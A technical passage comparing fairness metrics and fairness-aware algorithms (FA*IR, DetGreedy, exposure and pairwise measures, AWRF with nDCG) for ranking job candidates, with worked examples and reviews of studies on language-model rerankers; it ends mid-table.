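Zehlike and colleagues give a real list that resembles Ranker 2's. In January 2017, a search for economists on the job platform XING returned a woman in first place, followed by nine men. With the same settings, this list passes the test through eighth place and fails at ninth. A test this lenient will miss a good deal of under-representation in a short list, and it also ignores over-representation of the protected group.

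Testing many prefixes creates many chances of a false alarm, so Zehlike and colleagues calculate a stricter threshold for each prefix. For a list of 100 and a minimum share of 0.4, it is 0.022 instead of 0.1. They found no threshold that gives the intended error rate for a list of 40 with that minimum share, so the example uses the unadjusted test. The effect is small with only ten places, since rankings generated by the coin would fail about 11% of the time instead of 10%.

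A bigger problem is that the coin has the same chance of picking group B at every place, however many B candidates are left. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the coin with random draws from the actual pool, so the chance of drawing a B candidate next is the number of B candidates left divided by the number of people left. This changes the result for Ranker 2. Of the 120 possible sets of seven people from this pool, only four contain just one B candidate, a probability of 3.3% compared with the coin's 16%.

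Their method also accounts for testing every prefix. It counts how many random orders of the pool contain any prefix at least as improbable as the worst one observed. The four B candidates can be placed in the ten positions in 210 ways. Ten of these (4.8%) are at least as extreme as Ranker 2's order, so Ranker 2 fails at a significance level of 10%. Ranker 1 passes because 74 of the 210 (35%) are at least as extreme as its order.

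The two methods' results start to differ once the selected places exceed about 10% of the pool, which is common in hiring. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues applied both methods to students ranked by grades at an elite university. In one cohort, women were over-represented higher in the ranking, so only men remained at the bottom. The test that draws from the pool gave this ranking a score of 1.68% and flagged it, but the coin-based test did not flag it. For a fixed pool of candidates, the test that draws from the pool is the better choice.

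### Mean exposure per group

A group's mean exposure is the sum of its members' weights divided by the size of the group.

| | Group A | Group B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker 1 | 0.514 | 0.365 | 0.71 |
| Ranker 2 | 0.440 | 0.476 | 1.08 |

By this metric, Ranker 2 is nearly fair and slightly favours group B, although three of the four B candidates are in the last three places. B1 accounts for more than half of the group's exposure. In the average, this offsets the low exposure of B2, B3 and B4, even though they don't benefit from the attention B1 gets.

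The result also depends on the attention curve. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2021) uses a logarithmic curve that gives the first two places the same weight. Kuhlman and colleagues give each place a weight of 1 divided by its rank, which falls much faster.

| Attention curve | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First two places equal, then 1/log₂(place) | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 1/log₂(1 + place) | 0.71 | 1.08 |
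| 1/place | 0.49 | 1.26 |

Ranker 2 is closer to equality under all three curves, but which group it favours depends on the curve. Data on how far recruiters read would be a better basis for choosing a curve than convention. Without such data, it's worth calculating the ratio with at least two curves.

### Exposure relative to merit

Singh and Joachims proposed that a group's exposure should be proportional to its merit. The metric divides each group's mean exposure by its mean merit and then takes the ratio:

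(B's exposure / B's merit) / (A's exposure / A's merit)

Half of group B and two thirds of group A are qualified, so mean merit is 0.50 for B and 0.67 for A. The ratio of group B's exposure per unit of merit to group A's is 0.95 for Ranker 1 and 1.44 for Ranker 2. Ranker 1 is now the nearly fair one, and Ranker 2 gives group B 44% more exposure for its merit than group A. Singh and Joachims call this measure the disparate treatment ratio. Raj and Ekstrand call it the exposed utility ratio because they regard exposure as an outcome of the ranking.

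The metric needs merit scores with a meaningful zero. If the employer had scored unqualified people 1 and qualified people 2, the results would be 0.79 and 1.20, even though the candidates and rankings would be the same. Ratings from 1 to 5 therefore don't suit this metric unless the tester can explain why a 4 deserves twice the exposure of a 2. If a group has no qualified members, the calculation divides by zero.

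Proportional exposure may also be impossible in a single list. The six engineers had almost identical merit, but one of them had to be ranked first and another last. One solution is to average over many rankings. Diaz and colleagues imagine an ideal ranker that always puts qualified people above unqualified people and shuffles those with equal merit. Each group's target is the average exposure it would get from that ranker. Their measure, expected exposure loss, adds up the squared differences between the groups' actual and target exposure. Raj and Ekstrand include it in their comparison.

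In the example, group B's total exposure under the ideal ranker would be 1.72. Ranker 1 gives it 1.46 and Ranker 2 gives it 1.91, so their losses are 0.135 and 0.068. Ranker 1's loss is higher because it puts two A candidates first among six equally qualified people, which would be a real bias if it happened in every search. Ranker 2 comes closer to the target even though it places B2 below two unqualified A candidates, because a group's total exposure can be about right while individual members are in the wrong places.

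### Comparing pairs

Pairwise metrics count how often the B candidate ranks higher across all possible pairs of one A and one B candidate. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, and a fair result is 12. The B candidate ranks higher in 7 pairs (29%) under Ranker 1 and in 6 (25%) under Ranker 2.

The metric needs no attention curve or cut-off, but it assumes that every place matters equally. Moving past someone into first place counts as much as moving past someone into ninth. This is reasonable if the employer uses the whole order, for example as a waiting list, but not if nobody reads past the top five.

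A version that accounts for merit uses only pairs in which one person is qualified and the other isn't, and measures how often the qualified person ranks higher. Both rankers place every qualified A candidate above every unqualified B candidate. In the four pairs with a qualified B candidate and an unqualified A candidate, Ranker 1 places the qualified candidate higher in all four and Ranker 2 in two. The gap in accuracy between the groups is 0 for Ranker 1 and 0.5 for Ranker 2.

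This is the most direct evidence against Ranker 2, because both of its mistakes put a qualified B candidate below an unqualified A candidate. But it is based on four pairs and on merit scores that may be biased. The metric also doesn't measure how a ranker orders candidates of equal merit, so it doesn't reflect that Ranker 1 put A1 and A2 first.

When merit scores have many levels, some mistakes are worse than others. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) introduces an error measure that gives more weight to wrongly ordered pairs with a large difference in merit. Each group's error covers all pairs that include a member of that group. A wrongly ordered pair with one candidate from A and one from B counts in both groups' errors, whichever candidate it harmed, so a small difference between the two errors doesn't show that mistakes harm both groups equally.

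### AWRF

AWRF compares the groups' shares of total exposure with their target shares:

AWRF = 1 − distance(exposure shares, target shares)

Group B gets 32% of the exposure from Ranker 1 and 42% from Ranker 2, against its target of 40%. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, measure the distance between actual and target exposure with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as the 2022 TREC track did. Subtracting the divergence, computed with base-2 logarithms, from 1 gives a score of 0.995 for Ranker 1 and 0.9997 for Ranker 2.

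Both scores are high, but every possible order of these ten people has an AWRF of at least 0.98. Even if group B took the bottom four places, the score would be 0.987. Someone in last place still has a weight of 0.29, so a group's share of exposure can't fall very far when the ranker lists the whole pool. The divergence then makes small differences even smaller. Scores can be much lower when a list leaves out part of the pool, because a group can then have no exposure.

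Using the plain difference between the shares as the distance gives 0.92 for Ranker 1 and 0.98 for Ranker 2. The rankers stay in the same order, but the gap between them is easier to see. An AWRF score means little unless the tester also reports the distance function and the lowest possible score for that pool. Readers also need to check the direction of the scale, because Raj and Ekstrand report the distance itself, so 0 is fair.

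AWRF handles any number of groups and accepts partial membership, such as the probabilities that LinkedIn estimates. Like NDKL, it doesn't show whether a group has too much or too little exposure, so each group's share should appear beside it.

### nDCG and the combined score

nDCG multiplies each candidate's merit score by the weight of their place, adds up the results and divides by the highest total that any order of the pool could reach. (Some versions use 2^merit − 1 in place of merit, which rewards top candidates more.)

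Ranker 1 puts all six qualified people first and has an nDCG of 1. Ranker 2 has a DCG of 3.26 out of a possible 3.30, which gives an nDCG of 0.988. It ranks one qualified person below two unqualified people, but this lowers its nDCG by only about 1% because places six to eight have similar weights. A serious mistake about one person can therefore have little effect on nDCG.

Multiplying AWRF by nDCG gives a single score that is high only if both are high. In the example, which algorithm wins depends on the distance function used in AWRF.

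| Distance used in AWRF | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.995 × 1 = 0.995 | 0.9997 × 0.988 = 0.987 | Ranker 1 |
| Difference between shares | 0.92 × 1 = 0.92 | 0.98 × 0.988 = 0.97 | Ranker 2 |

When the fairness and quality scores are multiplied, the one that varies more across the rankers has more influence on the result, even though the product seems to weigh them equally. With the Jensen–Shannon version, AWRF barely varies here, so nDCG largely determines how the rankers compare.

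Rampisela's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, posted online in April 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about other combined measures. Some tracked only fairness or only relevance, and others were inconsistent. The thesis studied fairness to individual items rather than to groups, so the result applies here by analogy. One recommendation is to measure fairness and relevance separately. Another is to work out the best combinations of the two that the data allows, explicitly choose the preferred balance, and measure each ranker's distance from it.

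### Why the two rankers change places

| Metric | Fair value | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Closer to fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, top five | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | Tie |
| Impact ratio, top seven | 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | Ranker 1 |
| Skew of group B, top seven | 0 | −0.34 | −1.03 | Ranker 1 |
| FA\*IR, unadjusted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Tie |
| Prefix test with draws from the pool | Above 10% | 35% | 4.8% | Ranker 1 |
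| Exposure ratio | 1 | 0.71 | 1.08 | Ranker 2 |
| Exposure relative to merit | 1 | 0.95 | 1.44 | Ranker 1 |
| Expected exposure loss | 0 | 0.135 | 0.068 | Ranker 2 |
| Pairs won by group B | 12 of 24 | 7 | 6 | Ranker 1 |
| Gap in pairwise accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Ranker 1 |
| AWRF, Jensen–Shannon | 1 | 0.995 | 0.9997 | Ranker 2 |

The metrics disagree because they weight the same three moves differently. Group B gains a lot of exposure, since B1's rise from third to first adds 0.50 while the falls of B2 and B3 together subtract less than 0.06. In pairwise comparisons, B1 gains two wins but B2 and B3 together lose three, so the group loses slightly. At top seven, the group loses half of its places because B2 drops off the shortlist and B1 was already on it. At top five, the group's number of places stays the same because none of the three moves crosses that cutoff.

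The result also depends on whether the tester accounts for merit. Ranker 1 gives group B too little exposure if the groups should get equal exposure, but almost the right amount if exposure should be proportional to merit.

### What studies of the metrics found

Kuhlman and colleagues proved that several common metrics that don't use merit scores agree when the chance of finding a member of the protected group steadily rises or steadily falls from the top of the list to the bottom. Exposure, pairwise and several prefix measures then all reach their fairest value at the same point, so a developer who optimises one also optimises the others.

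A ranker that kept producing lists like Ranker 2's would violate this condition, because group B would be common in first place, absent from the middle and common again at the end. This could happen if a recruiter's software reserved one prominent place for an under-represented group and ranked everyone else as before.

The team designed a statistical test of whether a set of rankings meets the condition and tried it on American football. About 90 experts ranked their top ten quarterbacks every week for 15 weeks, and the protected group was the quarterbacks from one of the league's two conferences. The condition seemed to hold in 10 of the 15 weeks. So the metrics agree often enough for their agreement to be useful, but it can't be assumed.

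Kuhlman and colleagues also simulated rankings in which the protected group made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the candidates. They scaled every metric from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most unfair. When a 20% minority was ranked entirely at the bottom, the pairwise metric gave 1 but most others gave about 0.5. They therefore recommend the pairwise metric for measuring bias, especially against a minority. This recommendation is relevant to disabled and LGBTQ+ candidates, who are usually a small part of the pool.

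Raj and Ekstrand compared metrics on real search and recommendation systems. One dataset came from the book website GoodReads, where four algorithms recommended books to 5,000 users and women authors were the protected group. The others came from TREC's 2019 and 2020 searches for scholarly papers, which had 14, 23 and 5 competing systems in three tasks. The groups in these tasks reflected the level of economic development associated with the papers' authors.

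The metrics often put the systems in different orders, and pairs of metrics that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. The most consistent pair was expected exposure loss and AWRF with a target of equal exposure for each group. These results are good evidence that the metrics aren't interchangeable, but weak evidence about which pairs agree, because with four systems a single swap of neighbours lowers Kendall's τ from 1 to 0.67. None of the data concerned hiring, and Raj and Ekstrand couldn't tell which design choices caused the disagreements.

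Schumacher and colleagues compared 11 fairness metrics theoretically, checking each against 13 properties a metric might need, such as having fixed limits and showing which group is at a disadvantage. Most metrics had only a few of the properties. They did worst when the ranker orders the whole population, as with a common pool of job applicants. The exposure ratio, for example, has no upper limit as lists get longer.

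Rampisela's thesis gives further evidence that fairness scores can be misleading. It cites earlier work in which two measures, both running from 0 (fair) to 1 (unfair), gave the same set of systems scores of 0 to 0.04 and 0.6 to 1. The systems looked almost perfectly fair on the first measure and moderately to extremely unfair on the second. Rampisela rescales several measures so that the ends of the scale are the fairest and least fair results possible with the data. Rescaling AWRF in the same way would make its scores easier to interpret.

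The thesis also shows how group averages can hide differences between people. In one example, a group of 11 users received recommendations with an average nDCG of 0.55, and a group of 901 users had an average of 0.47. The Gini index, which is 0 for perfect equality, was 0.04 between the groups but 0.45 between individuals. Ranker 2 has the same problem on a small scale, although its candidates are being ranked rather than receiving recommendations. B1 has three times the exposure of any other B candidate, which the group's average hides. Measuring only individuals isn't enough either, because *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) found that no existing individual measure can reliably replace a group measure.

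### Missing labels, several groups and empty groups

Suppose B1's group is unknown. The simplest treatment is to leave B1 in the list, so that everyone else keeps their place, and exclude B1 from the groups' averages. Ranker 2's exposure ratio then falls from 1.08 to 0.69, and Ranker 1's falls from 0.71 to 0.62. With this one label missing at the top of its list, Ranker 2 goes from seeming to favour group B to clearly disadvantaging it.

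Another option is to treat "unknown" as its own group, as Raj and Ekstrand did for some metrics on GoodReads, where many authors' genders were missing. Doing so shows how much exposure goes to people without labels, and so how much the results could change. Raj and Ekstrand dropped Yang and Stoyanovich's prefix measures from their experiment, partly because these measures count a list with fewer than ten labelled items as perfectly fair.

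With more than two groups, the exposure ratio and the pairwise metric must be calculated separately for each pair of groups. AWRF and expected exposure loss give one number for all groups, which is why Raj and Ekstrand favour AWRF for single rankings and expected exposure loss for fairness relative to merit over many rankings. But a single number can hide serious harm to a small group. If disabled people are 2% of the pool and receive no exposure, they add at most two percentage points to the difference in shares. MinSkew has the opposite weakness because the smallest group often determines its value.

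Some jobs have no candidates from a group, or none who are qualified. Ratios then become infinite or impossible to calculate. AWRF can still be calculated, but if its target is taken from the pool, a group's absence does not worsen the score, as with people aged 55 or over in Barcelona.

Software may silently skip such jobs or replace the missing result with 0 or 1. Skipping is acceptable if the tester skips the same jobs for every ranker and reports how many. If a job produces an infinite ratio for one ranker but not another, dropping it only for the first removes one of that ranker's worst results, and the rankers are no longer compared on the same jobs.

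### Choosing metrics before seeing results

*A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) notes that the literature still has no clear criterion for choosing a fairness measure. When comparing rankers, the most defensible basis for the choice is how the employer will use the list, because that determines which differences in rank affect anyone.

| How the employer uses the list | Main metric | What to fix in advance |
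|---|---|---|
| Interviews everyone in the top k | Impact ratio at k, with the number of people from each group | k, plus one cut-off above and one below it |
| Reads from the top and stops at an unpredictable place | Prefix test with draws from the pool | Last place to test, significance level |
| Runs many searches and mostly contacts people near the top | Exposure ratio over all searches, or AWRF for several groups | Attention curve, target, distance function |
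| Uses the whole order, such as a waiting list | Share of pairs that each group wins | How to count tied candidates |

If the merit scores come from a source the tester trusts, the gap in pairwise accuracy is always worth adding because it shows whether qualified people from one group rank below unqualified people from another. nDCG belongs in a separate column, and a ranker must reach a minimum nDCG before its fairness score counts.

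Before running any ranker, the tester should name one main metric and one tie-breaker, and write down how to treat missing labels and empty groups. The report can include other metrics, but they don't change the choice of ranker. With impact ratio as the main metric and pairwise accuracy as the tie-breaker, an employer who interviews seven people would choose Ranker 1, whatever its exposure ratio. An employer who interviews five would find the two rankers tied on impact ratio and choose Ranker 1 for its pairwise accuracy.

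## Running different rankers on the same pool

A tester runs the rankers after settling the pool, the group labels, the merit scores and the metrics. The rankers range from formulas that count words to large language models. Some score each candidate alone, while others process several candidates together.

### How each kind of ranker orders people

A keyword ranker counts the words that a résumé shares with the job description. BM25, the usual formula, gives more weight to rare words, gives less credit each time a word is repeated, and adjusts for text length. It can't recognise synonyms, so a nurse whose résumé uses another country's title for the job may get no credit for the most important word in the job description.

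Embedding models, such as the eleven that Jouanneau and colleagues compared, reduce this problem because they assign similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The numbers also reflect other associations the model has learned, which may include ones between occupations and gender.

A learned ranker calculates a score from features such as years of experience, using weights fitted to past examples. RankNet, an older and widely used method, trains on pairs of candidates. If it scores the worse-rated candidate higher, training adjusts the weights.

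Some language models score one candidate at a time. MonoT5 takes a query and a text, predicts the word "true" or "false", and uses the probability of "true" as the score. RankLLaMA computes the score from the model's internal state at the end of the text. Rank1 generates reasoning before it produces a judgment. Because these models score each candidate separately, adding an applicant can change other candidates' ranks but not their scores.

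Other language models, such as RankZephyr and ReasonRank, read several texts together and return them in ranked order. They can read only a limited number at once, so they usually sort a batch near the bottom of the list, then an overlapping batch further up, and so on until the best candidates reach the top. A candidate's final place can therefore depend on where they started and who else was in the batch.

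Fairness-aware rankers either change the data before training, add a fairness condition to training, or reorder a finished list. Reordering works with any ranker's output. FA\*IR and LinkedIn's DetGreedy are two well-known reordering algorithms.

### FA\*IR and DetGreedy step by step

FA\*IR applies its test of every prefix while it builds the list. Zehlike and colleagues give these steps:

1. Choose the length of the list, the minimum share for the protected group and the significance level.
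2. Calculate how many protected candidates the list needs by each place to pass the test.
3. Put the protected candidates in one queue and everyone else in another, both sorted by score.
4. If the list would otherwise fall short at the next place, add the best remaining protected candidate.
5. If not, add the best remaining candidate from either queue. In a tie, the protected candidate goes first.

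Zehlike and colleagues prove that the algorithm's list minimizes the margin by which anyone left out is better qualified than someone included, among lists that pass the test and keep each group in order of score. Anyone who loses a place to a less qualified candidate is outside the protected group, and the algorithm's designers can identify each such person.

DetGreedy gives every group both a minimum and a maximum. Geyik and colleagues describe it like this:

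1. Choose a target share for each group.
2. At each place *k*, multiply *k* by each target share. Rounding down gives the group's minimum so far, and rounding up gives its maximum.
3. If any groups are below their minimum, look at the best remaining candidate in each of them and add the one with the highest score.
4. If none are, do the same among the groups that haven't reached their maximum.

Suppose 40% of a large pool are women, and the ten best men all score higher than the best woman. The table shows the top ten under different settings, using FA\*IR without its correction for multiple tests. Exposure follows the same logarithmic curve as in the earlier examples.

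| Ranker | Top ten | Women | Women's share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | M M M M M M M M M M | 0 | 0% |
| FA\*IR, minimum 40% | M M M M W M M M W M | 2 | 15% |
| DetGreedy, target 40% | M M W M W M M W M W | 4 | 33% |
| FA\*IR, minimum 60% | M M W M W M W M W M | 4 | 33% |

A 40% setting means different things in DetGreedy and FA\*IR. DetGreedy targets a 40% share, while FA\*IR accepts any list that chance could plausibly have produced from a 40% share. DetGreedy would therefore look much fairer if a tester set both algorithms to 40%. Raising FA\*IR's minimum to 60% gives nearly the same list as DetGreedy at 40%.

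When women have the highest scores, FA\*IR would allow ten women in the top ten, whereas DetGreedy would allow four and fill the other six places with lower-scoring men.

DetGreedy can fail when there are four or more groups. Suppose two groups should each have a third of the places and two smaller groups should each have a sixth. If the two best candidates come from the two smaller groups, DetGreedy puts them first and second. The top three should include one person from each larger group, but only one of those places is left. Combining gender with age bands can easily produce four or more groups.

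Geyik and colleagues tested DetGreedy and three alternatives on a million simulated ranking tasks for each number of groups from two to ten. DetGreedy had the highest nDCG of the four but missed more minimums as the number of groups grew. DetConstSort, the alternative that Ghosh and colleagues tested with guessed labels, always meets the minimums if there are enough candidates, because it can move people it has already placed.

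An exact search for the best list that meets every limit is also possible, but slow. *Optimal Fair Ranking*, by Parletta and Napoli of the company Akkodis, describes a method whose running time grows roughly as the length of the list raised to the power of the number of candidate types. Three yes-or-no attributes can produce eight types. For a list of 100 candidates, that means on the order of 10¹⁶ steps, compared with 10,000 for two types.

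LinkedIn chose DetGreedy for its recruiter search, partly because it was simple to implement. In a three-week experiment in 2018, half of several hundred thousand users got the reordered results. The share of searches that met the minimum for each gender throughout the list rose from 33% to 95%, while the number of messages recruiters sent hardly changed. LinkedIn ran the test itself and measured the condition DetGreedy was written to meet. The results show that the algorithm worked on a live product, but not that the underlying scores were fair.

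### What to hold equal

Samuel and colleagues ran MonoT5 and Rank1 on the same Wikipedia collection with different queries and first-stage searches (the searches whose results these models reorder). The table gives nDCG for the top ten results.

| First-stage search | Query | MonoT5 | Rank1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keywords | 0.391 | 0.503 |
| BM25 | Sentence | 0.721 | 0.721 |
| Embeddings | Sentence | 0.717 | 0.693 |
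| BM25 and embeddings combined | Sentence | 0.713 | 0.763 |

Either MonoT5 or Rank1 can do better, or they can tie, depending on the set-up. If a tester gave MonoT5 a keyword query and Rank1 a sentence query, most of the resulting gap would come from the difference in queries. In hiring, every ranker should therefore get the same job description in the same form.

The first-stage search can also create a false difference in fairness, because it determines the mix of candidates that each ranker receives.

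The rankers also need the same text from each résumé. If one product removes names before ranking and another doesn't, their rankings may differ because of the names rather than the models. An employer choosing between complete products will want to include that difference, but a researcher comparing models should give both models the same version of each résumé.

Ties are common when a language model scores people from 1 to 5, and the sorting software may keep tied candidates in the order of the data file. If a synthetic pool lists all the men before the women, every tie between a man and a woman then favours the man. A ranker with finer scores would have few ties and would look fairer. An evaluator can correct for this by breaking ties at random, using the same random orders for every ranker, and averaging the results.

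Prompts can differ in a way that affects only one protected attribute. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) instructed language models not to judge candidates by nationality, disability, religion, sexuality, gender, family status or race, but left age off the list. If a tester used this prompt for one model and a prompt that mentions age for another, a gap in how they rank older people might come from the instructions. Using the same prompt for all models helps, but it may suit some models better than others, so it's safer to try several wordings on every model.

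Input order matters most for models that process several candidates together. If the starting list puts foreign applicants near the bottom and a model tends to keep the order it receives, its ranking will reproduce that disadvantage. Shuffling the candidates before each run separates the model's effect on the ranking from that of the starting order.

A language model may also give different answers to the same prompt, so a single run can make one model look fairer than another by chance. Repeating the run several times shows how much the model's results vary. Anzenberg and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o cost $10.50 per 1,000 candidate-job pairs, so five runs on 10,000 pairs would have cost about $525.

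Tuning effort is harder to equalise. If a company spends months adjusting its own ranker and gives a competitor one untested prompt, the comparison partly measures the extra work. Each ranker should get the same number of tuning attempts, using jobs that aren't part of the final test. Published comparisons often use default settings instead, which takes little work and is easy to repeat but favours methods whose defaults suit the data.

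### Why fairness needs comparing at equal quality

A ranker can look fairer simply because it is worse at recognising merit. Suppose ranker X has an nDCG of 0.95 and an exposure ratio of 0.80, while ranker Y, which looks fairer, has 0.88 and 0.90. The employer could reorder X's list with DetGreedy. If that lowered X's nDCG to 0.92 and raised its exposure ratio to 0.95, X would beat Y on both measures.

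The tester runs each ranker with several strengths of fairness adjustment, for example FA\*IR with minimum protected-group shares from 0.1 to 0.7. Plotting nDCG against fairness for every run gives a trade-off curve for each ranker, so the tester can compare the rankers' fairness at the same nDCG. A product with no adjustable setting gives only one point, but the tester can still check whether another ranker's curve passes above it. This comparison doesn't help if the merit scores are biased, because nDCG then measures how closely each ranking follows the biased scores.

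Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) found in *Scoring Is Not Enough* that rankers that score each candidate from that candidate's own attributes and then sort everyone by score can't reach the best trade-offs, however well developers train them.

Suppose a pool has two people from group A and two from group B, all with the same merit. A ranker that gives each group a different fixed score can produce only A A B B or B B A A, so the average exposure is 0.82 for the group ranked first and 0.47 for the other. The order A B B A is equally good on merit and narrows the gap, with averages of 0.72 for group A and 0.57 for group B. A method that fills the list one place at a time can produce this order because it takes account of who is already on the list.

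Singh and colleagues compared ranking algorithms on simulated pools of eight candidates, small enough to check every possible order. They trained a scoring ranker with different weights on quality and fairness, and its trade-off curve fell well below the best possible one. It nearly matched the curve for the best fixed scores, so poor training wasn't the cause. An algorithm that chose the best next person at each step came close to the optimum when quality counted for more than fairness. Another, which kept the four most promising partial lists at each step, came closer.

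The reordering methods also did better overall on pools of ten criminal defendants, where the rankers had to estimate merit. The team chose these methods as simple examples of their type, so the results are better evidence about the limits of scoring than about which method to use.

### Six language-model rerankers on Wikipedia articles

Samuel and colleagues tested whether models that reason before ranking are fairer than models that don't. They compared three reasoning rerankers (Rank1, ReasonRank and Qwen3-Reranker) with three others (MonoT5, RankZephyr and RankLLaMA) on the TREC 2022 collection.

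The collection's queries are based on WikiProjects, groups of volunteer editors who work on a subject such as sailing. An article counts as relevant if the project has tagged it. The eight attributes include the gender and occupation of people with biographies, the location of the subject, and the article's age, popularity and place in the alphabet. The target distribution gives equal weight to the groups' shares of the relevant articles and to world population figures.

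In the tests with ordinary searches, the rerankers' nDCG ranged from 0.27 to 0.77, while AWRF stayed between 0.333 and 0.344. The team concluded that reasoning neither helped nor harmed fairness. However, AWRF might also have been stable because it had little room to vary.

The table shows the team's oracle ranking, a list built from the correct relevance judgements, and the six rerankers' versions of it. Using the oracle removes most of the difficulty of finding relevant articles. The team reported the gender results as AWRF multiplied by nDCG, so the last column divides them by nDCG to estimate fairness alone.

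| Ranking | nDCG | AWRF, all attributes | Gender, AWRF × nDCG | Gender, estimated AWRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle list | 0.886 | 0.352 | 0.868 | 0.98 |
| RankZephyr | 0.972 | 0.353 | 0.901 | 0.93 |
| ReasonRank | 1.000 | 0.350 | 0.926 | 0.93 |
| RankLLaMA | 0.825 | 0.345 | 0.808 | 0.98 |
| MonoT5 | 1.000 | 0.345 | 0.901 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-Reranker | 0.923 | 0.350 | 0.891 | 0.97 |
| Rank1 | 0.996 | 0.348 | 0.936 | 0.94 |

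Even the oracle, with almost perfect relevance, has an AWRF for all attributes of only about 0.35. This doesn't show that 0.35 is the highest possible score, because the oracle was designed for relevance, not fairness. A better check would be to build the fairest and least fair top ten from the same 500 articles and see where the rerankers fall between them. Without those limits, we can't tell whether the range of 0.333 to 0.353 is trivial or covers most of what was achievable.

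The scores are probably low because the overall metric appears to combine all eight attributes, which creates a huge number of small groups. Ten articles can represent at most ten of them. If the groups represented in the top ten account for 17% of the target distribution, AWRF can't exceed about 0.35, even if the ranker divides exposure among them perfectly.

The gender scores do differ between rankers. RankLLaMA has the lowest combined score because its nDCG is low, but its estimated fairness is among the highest. MonoT5 has perfect relevance and the lowest estimated fairness. These fairness estimates come from dividing the combined score by nDCG, which is only approximate when nDCG is well below 1 because both numbers are averages over many queries.

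Samuel and colleagues treat the combined scores as essentially fairness scores because nDCG is close to 1, and they describe the reasoning models as slightly fairer. But RankLLaMA and Qwen3-Reranker don't have an nDCG close enough to 1 for their combined scores to be read that way. Among the four rerankers with an nDCG above 0.97, the two reasoning models do about as well as RankZephyr and better than MonoT5.

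The study is good evidence that reasoning made little difference to this overall score. It is much weaker evidence on whether the models are equally fair to women, and almost no evidence on how they treat job applicants. Most articles aren't about a person, and a tag from volunteer editors is very different from a judgement that someone can do a job.

### Fairness-aware rankers on data about people

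*A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*, by Rus, Yates and de Rijke, compared FA\*IR with three methods that change the candidates' data before RankNet trains on it. The study used online biographies from 28 occupations and XING profiles from 44.

CIF-Rank estimates how much gender has affected each candidate's data and adjusts the data accordingly. LFR replaces each person with a blend of typical profiles, chosen so that men and women have the same chance of matching each profile. iFair is designed to keep people with similar qualifications close together in the data, whatever their gender. The table shows average results for the top ten, with RankNet on unchanged data in the first row.

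| Method | Biographies: nDCG | Biographies: protected gender | XING: nDCG | XING: protected gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankNet alone | 0.86 | 20% | 0.57 | 30% |
| CIF-Rank | 0.93 | 22% | 0.79 | 32% |
| LFR | 0.77 | 26% | 0.70 | 32% |
| iFair | 0.52 | 27% | 0.97 | 30% |
| FA\*IR, minimum 50% | 0.98 | 33% | 0.98 | 38% |
| FA\*IR, minimum 90% | 0.90 | 77% | 0.93 | 38% |

On the biographies, iFair increases the protected gender's share slightly more than LFR, but its nDCG is far lower. The study doesn't compare the two methods at equal nDCG, so it can't show which has the better trade-off.

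FA\*IR with a 50% minimum beats all three methods on both measures, but it may have had an advantage. Reordering a list to add women or men wouldn't normally raise nDCG from 0.57 to 0.98, so FA\*IR probably worked directly from the candidates' scores, while the other methods relied on RankNet's predictions of them. FA\*IR also needs each candidate's gender when it ranks them, unlike LFR and iFair.

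Another problem with the nDCG figures for the biographies is that they partly measure agreement with gender stereotypes. Rus and colleagues wanted to simulate a biased ranking, so they scored the candidates with word embeddings known to contain those stereotypes.

LFR also had opposite effects in different occupations, even though it looks helpful on average. In the biographies, it increased the under-represented gender's share in 20 of the 28 occupations but made the top ten less diverse in seven. On XING, it increased the share of the gender that was already over-represented in 17 of 44 occupations.

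### Rankings built from pairwise judgements

Recruiters or language models may find it easier to choose between two candidates than to score each one. An algorithm then turns many such choices into a ranking. *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2026) tested what happens when the choices are biased.

In their simulations, two groups had equal skill on average, but the judges underestimated one of them. The team compared several algorithms:

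- David's Score uses each candidate's wins and losses, and gives more credit for beating strong opponents.
- RankCentrality treats the comparisons as a network and ranks people by how often a random walk towards winners would reach them.
- GNNRank trains a neural network on the pattern of wins.
- Fairness-Aware PageRank also uses a random walk but divides the total weight equally between the groups.

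Among these four, Fairness-Aware PageRank came closest to the true order when the judges were biased. This result partly follows from the design, because both the simulation and the algorithm assume that the groups are equally skilled. Fairness-Aware PageRank also gave the disadvantaged group slightly too much exposure. Reordering GNNRank's list with FA\*IR could reduce the overall error further, but it didn't fix the larger errors in ranking the disadvantaged group when successful candidates appeared in more comparisons.

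The team then used real judgements about which of two photographed people looked older. They kept 4,806 photographs, with equal numbers of men and women at each age. The judges tended to see women as younger than men of the same age. On these data, Fairness-Aware PageRank was less accurate than the other methods, which Ahnert and colleagues attribute to the smaller bias and the sparser comparisons. The best method therefore depends on how biased the judgements are, which an employer usually doesn't know.

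The choice of pairs also has to stay the same. When previous winners were more likely to be compared again, the simulation's rankings became less accurate for the disadvantaged group. If two algorithms use different sets of pairs, their results may differ because of who was compared with whom.

### Eightfold's comparison with its own product

Anzenberg and colleagues compared Eightfold's Match Score with nine language models on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. They concluded that Match Score was more accurate and fairer. They all work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

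The study's strengths are that every model got the same résumé text with personal details removed, and that the candidates had reported their own gender or race. Accuracy in the table is the chance that a model scores a successful pair above an unsuccessful one, where success means an interview, an offer or a job. The other columns give the lowest impact ratio for any group.

| Model | Accuracy | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
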